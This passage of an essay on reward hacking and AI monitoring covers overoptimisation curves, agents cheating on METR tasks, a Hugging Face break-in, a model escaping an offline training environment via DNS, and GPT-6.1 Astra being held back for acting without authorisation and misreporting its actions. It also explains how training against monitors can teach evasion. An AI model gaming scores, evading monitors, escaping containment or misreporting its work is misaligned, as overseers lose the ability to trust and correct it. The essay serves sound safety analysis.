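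Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is also very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if optimising it could make results worse on the true goal, though training may never find the policies that do so. They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its own corrected reward isn't hackable, and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. If the travel agent earned 80 true points before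 training and 85 after, it wasn't hacking under this definition, even if a better proxy would have taken it to 100. It would have been hacking if its score had fallen to 75. An operator who mainly wants to know whether training made things worse will find this definition more useful.

### Gao's curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges, because asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the gold model's judgements of pairs of answers. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

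The simplest method was best-of-$n$ selection, in which the model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The experimenters measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting model and the result. It is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they differ. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

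$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it wears off. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold score is 0.9 at a distance of 1 and peaks at 2.5 at a distance of 5. At 10 it is back to zero, which means that the optimised answers are no better than the starting model's. The proxy score goes on rising throughout.

These constants are only an illustration. A distance of 5 would require choosing from about 200 billion answers, and the experiments stopped at 60,000, a distance of about 3.2. The gold score started to fall within that range, so some real reward models must have had a larger $\beta$ relative to $\alpha$ than in this example. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

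Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, and moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain. Distance is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. An operator told that a model stayed within a distance of 3 can't tell whether that was too far without knowing which method the developer used.

Larger proxy models slowed the decline, and more training data helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A penalty for divergence during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings.

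"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links $\alpha$ to the regressional form of Goodhart's law and says the extremal form probably explains most of the decline. It says its models were probably not capable of the adversarial form and warns that the curves might break down once models are. The experiments also leave out errors in human judgment, because the gold model was correct by definition, whereas human judges can prefer an answer that only looks right.

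### What later work added

Some newer methods train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Correcting the training objective for answer length didn't prevent it either and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the features the models exploited. The paper used GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better instead of a gold reward model, so the result depends on how well another AI model grades answers.

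Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true reward over the starting model is at most roughly

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \ln(pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in the quality of answers, $K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln(pM)$, more optimisation can't bring further improvement, because the data don't hold enough information about which answers are better.

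Because of the logarithm, the peak rises slowly as data is added. If it were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40 percent, and doubling that to 600,000 would add less than 3 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The square root of the logarithm explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak when the labels were perfect, and 95 to 96 percent when random noise had reversed about a third of them. A plain logarithm did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The evidence is strong for very slow growth but weaker for this exact formula. They located each peak from the gold score. A developer with only a proxy can't do this and may stop too early or too late.

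Their proof implies that if the proxy is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, optimising it harder never lowers true reward on average, and the gain levels off. The decline in Gao's curves must then come from errors that an ideally calibrated proxy would not have. Nobody knows how to build such a proxy for something as broad as alignment.

### When agents turn to the scorer

All these experiments optimised answers against a fixed scorer that the model couldn't reach. Current agents can run code, read files and use networks, and some of them look for ways to get the score without doing the task.

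METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

Small differences in scoring can have such a large effect because the horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 percent. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 long tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 57 percent if the cheated attempts are left out. The horizon is shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure and longer under the other two rules.

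None of these rules gives the tester the information they need. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. For a tester interested in alignment, the share of attempts that involved cheating is the more important result, and a single time horizon doesn't show it.

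METR also investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and judged that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident suggests that a scorer can influence behaviour well outside the task it is meant to measure. It doesn't show how often agents act this way, and METR's judgement about motive depends on how it interpreted what the agents wrote and did.

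*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits. The travel agent could write longer and more apologetic messages because graders like them, invent a plausible explanation for a choice it made some other way, learn which phrases sway a particular AI grader, or edit the booking log that the grader reads. Wang and colleagues expect models to progress from the first of these to the last as they become more capable. That seems plausible for editing logs, which requires access and skill. Gao's results count against it for milder forms, because a larger model did not overoptimise the same proxy more than a smaller one did. The comparison covered only two sizes, however, and neither model could tamper with the scorer.

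### Training a model against its monitor

Developers may use a misbehaviour monitor in training by taking away reward whenever it flags something. The alarms will usually become rarer, but this can happen either because the model misbehaves less or because it misbehaves in ways the monitor doesn't recognise.

Suppose the travel agent misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 sessions, and a monitor with 90 percent recall and no false alarms flags 90 of them. After training, the monitor flags 9. The agent may now misbehave in 10 sessions, with recall unchanged, or it may still misbehave in 100, with recall down to 9 percent. The monitor's output is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

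The rewards can favour the second outcome even if nobody intends it. Suppose an honest session earns 10 points, misbehaviour earns 15, and an alarm deducts 20. If the monitor's recall is $r$, misbehaving earns $15 - 20r$ points on average. At 90 percent recall that is −3, so honesty earns more. But if the model tries a form of misbehaviour during training that the monitor catches only 20 percent of the time, that form earns 11 points on average and training reinforces it. The break-even recall is 25 percent. Raising the penalty for an alarm to 100 points lowers it to 5 percent, so the model has to hide better, but any form of misbehaviour that the monitor never catches still earns more than honesty.

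A model can learn to evade a monitor without understanding it or planning to deceive it. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned more reward more likely, and the calculation has no separate term for what the model really did. This is true whether the monitor reads actions, a chain of thought or activations. If it reads a chain of thought, for example, the easiest change may be to leave out the incriminating sentence while behaving the same way.

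Training against a monitor may produce lasting honesty if honest behaviour is easier to find than undetected misbehaviour. An agent has fewer ways to deceive a monitor that checks facts the agent can't alter, such as the airline's own record of a booking, than one that reads the agent's description of the booking. But the developer can't tell from the number of alarms alone whether the agent has become honest or learned to avoid detection. Probes can also fail after training that never used their scores, which is another possible reason for fewer alarms.

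Developers can keep one monitor out of training and use it only to measure the result. Discarding the training runs it flags still creates some selection pressure on it. Choosing the best of ten runs (best-of-$n$ selection with $n = 10$) applies mild pressure compared with thousands of training steps that each reward a lower alarm rate. The pressure grows if the team repeats the choice for every new model.

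### Automated researchers and held-out checks

A study from August 2026 is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Goodhart's law. In it, automated researchers (AI agents that carry out research) reduced ten alignment failures. These agents need a measure to optimise, so their success means that optimising against measures of misbehaviour can reduce misbehaviour. We would expect this from Gao's curves, in which true reward rises with optimisation before it falls.

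*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) explains why such results need careful checking. Multi-agent research systems optimise the evaluator's score directly, so the evaluator is the part most exposed to gaming, and the gap between its score and true quality is often large. One system, the Automated Alignment Researcher, searches for alignment methods by repeatedly keeping changes that raise a single number.

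The August study's most important evidence is therefore its held-out checks, which are tests the agents did not optimise against. These checks work well against the regressional form. If a method won partly because of lucky noise on the original test, its score will fall on the held-out test because that luck won't carry over.

A held-out test cannot expose errors that it shares with the original test. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, as before, and the noise has two parts, each with a variance of 0.5. One part is specific to each test, and the other, such as a grader's fondness for polite refusals, affects both. A method that scores 3 on the original test will score 2.25 on average on the held-out one. Its expected quality is still only 1.5, so the modest drop in score makes the result seem more reliable than it is.

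The held-out checks therefore tell us more about the ten failures if they measured them differently from the original scoring. New prompts with the same grader would mainly test whether the improvements were luck. A different grader would also test whether the agents had learned the first grader's preferences. Placing the model in long tasks with real tools would test whether an improvement in conversation carries over to those tasks. A check stops being held out if the agents, or the people running them, see its results and adjust the methods in response.

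Even excellent checks could miss other failures, because the ten failures were ones that somebody had already identified and could measure. Reducing them is valuable, but it is little evidence about failures that have no score, and a method that reduces one kind of misbehaviour may increase another that nobody measured. For instance, refusing more requests would lower many misbehaviour scores at once, so it is essential to also measure how often the treated models still complete legitimate work.

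### Why real failures don't fit neatly into the four forms

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, advise against using symptoms alone to assign a case to one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms. They call the forms "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because each form is defined by its mechanism, and different mechanisms can make quality fall in the same way while the score rises. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that the forms often occur together.

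| Form | What would have to be true | A test that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The chosen system was partly lucky | Its score falls back when the same kind of test is repeated |
| Extremal | Optimisation reached unfamiliar cases | Score and independent judgement agree on ordinary cases but not on extreme ones |
| Causal | A change raised the score without acting on quality | Changing only that feature moves the score but not the quality |
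| Adversarial | The system uses what it knows about the scoring for its own ends | Its behaviour changes with what it believes about the scoring |

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks could belong in several rows. It resembles the causal form if the model changed the result without doing the work, and the extremal form if the tasks had loopholes that only a very capable model could reach. The adversarial form fits better if the model knew that the tester would object and cheated anyway. The range from 11.3 to over 270 hours is equally compatible with all three.

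Agents that have learned to earn high scores have a reason to study whatever produces the score, even if they have no other goal that conflicts with the operator's. The Hugging Face incident, in which agents went to great lengths to learn about a scorer, may therefore be closer to the cobra effect, where the reward creates the problem, than to the adversarial behavior it resembles. Evaluation awareness complicates the test in the last row, because an agent that notices scoring may behave differently only because it takes the task to be an exercise.

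## How should the indicators be combined and acted on?

The travel agent's operator must use several imperfect readings to decide whether to let the agent run, restrict it or stop it. Averaging the readings into one health score is the simplest approach, but it can hide a poor result. In a hypothetical case, the agent scores 100 for integrity because its files match the approved copy, 95 for nearly normal energy use, and 45 for alignment because it passes 45 percent of its alignment tests. The average is 80, so with a pass mark of 75 the agent stays in service even though it failed more than half of those tests.

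### Averages and minimum requirements

An average lets a good reading make up for a bad one, but normal energy use does not help a customer whose agent bought something without permission. This agent passes even with a geometric mean, which penalises low values more heavily but still gives a score of 75.3. Giving alignment more weight makes the agent fail only if alignment counts for more than 43 percent of the total, assuming the other two readings share the rest equally.

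An operator could also raise the score by adding instruments. Four more hardware readings of 95 would lift the average from 80 to 89 with no change in the agent. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops saw the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easiest to get, as a major challenge for monitoring. A composite score has the same bias, because hardware readings are easier to collect than alignment test results and so carry more weight in the average.

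The alternative is to set a separate requirement for each reading, such as an exact match for integrity, energy use within a set range and a score of at least 90 for alignment. This agent then fails, and the operator can see why. Separate requirements also work better when one reading depends on another. If the hash doesn't match, the alignment score is for a different model, so the operator should treat alignment as unknown.

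If an agent must meet a minimum on every indicator, each added indicator makes a false failure more likely. If a healthy agent has a 5 percent chance of failing each of ten independent requirements, it will fail at least one about 40 percent of the time. Staff who see that many false failures may start to ignore them.

A summary score is still useful for deciding which agents to look at first, since someone who runs 500 agents can't study 1,500 readings every morning. Averaging also reduces noise when the readings measure the same thing. If four honesty tests each have a random error of 4 points, their average has an error of 2. A sensible compromise is to average only similar tests, apply the minimums, and use an overall score to rank the versions that meet every minimum.

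### When two monitors miss the same cases

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful cases. If their errors are independent, both miss the same case only 1 percent of the time. If they fail on exactly the same cases, the second monitor adds nothing, and the joint miss rate stays at 10 percent. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho \sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. Here this comes to $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore leaves 5.5 percent of harmful cases undetected, more than five times the figure for independent monitors.

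The operator also has to decide whether one alarm is enough to act on. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful. Each monitor has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Independent errors: harmful sessions caught | Independent errors: false alarms | Identical errors: harmful sessions caught | Identical errors: false alarms |
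|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either monitor flags the session | 99 | 19,898 | 90 | 9,999 |
| Both monitors flag the session | 81 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 |

If the two monitors' errors are independent, requiring both to agree raises precision from under 1 percent to 45 percent but misses nine more sessions than a single monitor would. The choice of rule makes no difference if the monitors make identical errors.

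The operator can measure the correlation by running both monitors on the same planted cases and counting how many both miss. If each misses 20 of 200 and they share 12 of those misses, the correlation is about 0.56, whereas independent monitors would share about two. The operator can't measure this on live traffic, because nobody knows about the cases that both monitors missed. Two monitors with identical errors would flag the same 90 sessions, and an operator could easily mistake their perfect agreement for proof that they had missed nothing.

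Monitors are more likely to fail together if they use the same model, learned from the same examples or read the same transcript. Adding a different kind of record can help. For example, a firewall exposed the ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system that combines several kinds of monitor. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, probes first screen the activations, an AI reviewer reads what they flag, and an investigating agent then reconstructs the suspicious cases. Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains that in sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person.

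This sequence saves computing and reviewers' time, but a person sees a harmful act only if every stage flags it. If each of four stages passed on 95 percent of the harmful acts it received, people would see only about 81 percent of them. OpenAI partly compensates by sending the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes didn't flag. Multiplying the number of harmful acts found in that sample by 20 estimates how many the probes missed, although the estimate leaves out any that the reviewer missed too. OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its employees' coding traffic go straight to the reviewer.

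Which activities are monitored can matter more than what share of misbehaviour the monitors catch. Diario TI reports that the attack on Hugging Face began during evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour.

### From a reading to an action

The right threshold depends on what the operator will do when an alarm goes off. Let $C_F$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm and $C_H$ the cost of ignoring a real one. If acting prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the alarm is real satisfies

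$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_H}.$$

Suppose pausing a harmless session costs \$2 and letting a harmful one continue costs \$1,000. Pausing is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above about 0.2 percent. About 0.9 percent of the alarms from the single monitor are real, so the operator should pause those sessions automatically, even though nearly all of them are harmless. Closing the customer's account might cost \$500 if the alarm is false, which raises the break-even probability to 33 percent, so a person should review the case first.

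Reviewers' time is another limit. The single monitor's 10,089 alarms would take 840 hours to review. In 200 hours, reviewers could check 2,400 of them and, if they chose at random, would find about 21 of the 90 real cases among the alarms. That would reduce recall from 90 percent for the detector to 21 percent for the whole process. Reviewing the highest scores first should help. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a second-hand account of a study in which AI models caught about 98 percent of reward hacking but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That is a precision of 40 percent, far better than in the example, but it could still overwhelm reviewers who have to check long agent logs.

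A threshold also has to allow for random variation. If each check uses 50 independent tests, an agent with a true pass rate of 94 percent on alignment tests will score below a threshold of 0.90 about 8 percent of the time. Weekly checks would then produce about four false alarms a year. With 200 tests per check, they would produce one every two years.

The operator has to choose the baseline, the earlier reading against which the current one is compared, just as carefully. Suppose the agent's score falls by half a point every week and the operator looks for a drop of more than two points. Comparing each week's score with the previous week's would never raise an alarm, although the score would fall 26 points in a year. Comparing each week's score with the score at release would raise one in the fifth week. A fixed baseline can become outdated as customers' requests change, so the operator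 should also rerun an unchanged set of tests. If scores fall on live traffic but not on those tests, the requests have probably changed.

Rao and colleagues list baselines and drift among the unsolved problems of monitoring. Workshop participants also asked how linking monitoring more closely to intervention affects the measurement of drift. An operator who corrects the agent after every alarm may see a steady score even as the agent needs correcting more and more often, so the number of corrections is worth recording too.

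### Who checks what, and when

Participants in the NIST workshops asked who should monitor, what, when and how, and who can act on a finding. Rao and colleagues documented these questions without settling them. The right schedule varies with the use, but an operator has to write down some answer before the first alarm. The travel agent's operator might choose these rules:

| Reading | When to check | What triggers action | Who acts, and how |
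|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model files | At every start and every hour | Any mismatch | Security staff stop the agent and set aside its alignment scores |
| Energy per request | Continuously | Twice the baseline for ten minutes | Infrastructure staff check token counts, then the agent's actions |
| Monitor score for a live session | Every session | Score above the threshold | Software pauses the session and a duty reviewer examines it |
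| Alignment tests | Monthly, and after any change to the model, instructions or tools | Any missed minimum | A team that didn't build the agent returns it to the previous version |

The monthly tests catch gradual changes, and the extra tests catch changes that the operator knows about. If a fault appears at a random time, monthly testing alone leaves it undiscovered for about two weeks on average.

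Records from different companies can be hard to combine. Rao and colleagues found that people struggle to collect logs from distributed systems, where communication delays make it impossible to capture every agent's state at once. A travel booking leaves records with the operator, the model's provider and the airline. If the airline's clock runs 40 seconds fast, a booking the agent made 20 seconds before the customer approved it will appear to have been made 20 seconds after. The operator can reduce such errors by synchronising clocks and attaching the same session number to every record.

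Deceptive behaviour is the only barrier Rao and colleagues list specifically under security monitoring. An agent may behave well only while it is being watched, so the operator should give a bad alignment reading more weight than a good one. A bad reading can justify taking away the agent's access to payments, but the operator shouldn't remove a spending limit on the strength of a good reading alone.

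### How quickly people respond

Responding to a problem can take longer than detecting it, as happened at OpenAI. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been offline. Diario TI reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The training run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

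OpenAI already expected teams to pause an activity unless they could conclusively show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false, according to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). If this alert was in that class, the run should have stopped about two hours earlier. In the same post, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

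IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI later proposed pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That pause wouldn't have helped in September, because somebody was looking at the alert within minutes. A rule that stops the run unless a person clears it would have worked better.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a service that can cut off a research job's access to a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that output stops within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. The system also "fails closed", denying all requests if the service itself breaks down. Faster shutdown shortens only the time after the decision to intervene, and it isn't clear how much of the delay in September came from deciding and how much from stopping the run.

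### Indicators reserved for checking

Because of Goodhart's law, an indicator that developers use to train a model or choose between versions becomes weaker evidence in the final check. The travel agent's operator could show developers one set of test scenarios, use a second to choose a version, and have a separate team keep a third secret until the final check just before release.

Even a secret set of test scenarios becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose it wrongly passes 10 percent of badly aligned versions, and developers submit a new bad version after each failure. If the results are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that one of the first five versions will pass. The testing team can slow this down by reporting only whether a version passed, recording every attempt and writing new scenarios after a failure. It can't avoid the problem altogether, because the test is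 useful only if its results can affect a release.

OpenAI's proposals for training reserve one signal in this way. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI doesn't want automated graders to see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning from monitors. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises tests and to block runs that exceed a threshold. But if developers measure recognition by what the model writes, repeated attempts to get below the threshold could select a model that recognises tests without mentioning it.

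### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission or gave an inaccurate account of its actions.

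Mint reports that the model had also become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to choose between persistence and the risk of unauthorised behaviour. In a composite score, the gain in persistence might have cancelled out the loss in honesty. OpenAI instead treated honesty and authorisation as separate requirements that the model had to meet.

The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a commercial release. It is weaker evidence about how well the tests work, since Jain's quoted remarks include neither scores nor a pass mark. OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and with this kind of comparison standards can slip gradually if each release only has to match the last one within a margin of error.

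Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to continue training from the same base model. The next version may well correct the faults, but OpenAI will be selecting it partly for passing the kinds of test that GPT-6.1 failed, so new scenarios would provide better evidence than rerunning the old ones. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back.

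### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company held back GPT-6.1, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

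A safety case combines indicators in an argument instead of adding them up. To argue that the travel agent won't make large unauthorised purchases, the operator might claim that the running model is the tested one, that it rarely attempts such purchases, that the monitor catches most attempts, and that staff can cancel a purchase in time. Each claim needs its own evidence. If the argument depends on all four claims, and the operator is 95 percent confident in each independently, confidence in the whole argument is only about 81 percent.

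With several layers of protection, harm occurs only if all of them fail. If alignment, containment and monitoring each failed independently in 10 percent of cases, all three would fail together in one case in 1,000. These failures could be correlated in a capable model, since a model that can break out of its environment may also be able to interfere with its monitor.

OpenAI's guidelines apply the idea of separate minimums to people. According to IT之家, several senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a run. These leaders' errors can also be correlated if they all read the same documents and answer to the same company. Mowshowitz would give vetoes to board members and technical staff as well. He also objects that the guidelines don't count a blocked attempt at a violation as an incident, and he doubts that following all of them would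 amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet. By November, according to Raj, the company required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Approval shows that someone accepted the safety case's argument, which could still be poor.

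### Evidence that outsiders could inspect

One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone can trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are common. An auditor with the right records could check several of OpenAI's claims.

| OpenAI's claim | Records or tests an auditor could ask for | What could remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on honesty and authorisation | Scores, transcripts and a pass mark dated before the tests | Whether the tests cover the situations that matter |
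| New monitors would have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack | Replay logs, false-alarm rates and results on unfamiliar attacks | How the monitors would handle an agent that adapts to them |
| Every agentic research job has an approved safety case | Control Room's job list, matched with approvals and dissents | Whether the arguments are sound |
| Control Room stops output within 35 seconds | An unannounced drill | How long people take to decide |

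The warning about the Hugging Face attack shows why the records matter. When OpenAI replayed the attack, its current monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before the point when the real agents broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran this test itself and that no independent validation had been published. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring because of that attack, so the replay didn't test the monitoring on an unfamiliar one. The September escape is better evidence because nobody staged it, though a single detected escape can't show how many went undetected.

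OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them, for instance in write-once storage. This would help investigators inside the company, but outsiders would also need a way to check that they were seeing the original archive. If OpenAI published a hash of each day's records, an auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed them since, without the company making the transcripts public. The hash wouldn't show whether the records were complete when they were hashed.

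AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) says that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee it. The institute wants to help develop shared practices and later standards, and isn't seeking to impose requirements, so for now its initiative gives outsiders no new right to these records.

An audit's success can depend on what the auditor has access to. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. An auditor who received only test scores and transcripts of GPT-6.1 Astra could check OpenAI's account of its behaviour but might be no more able than that team to find a goal the tests had missed.
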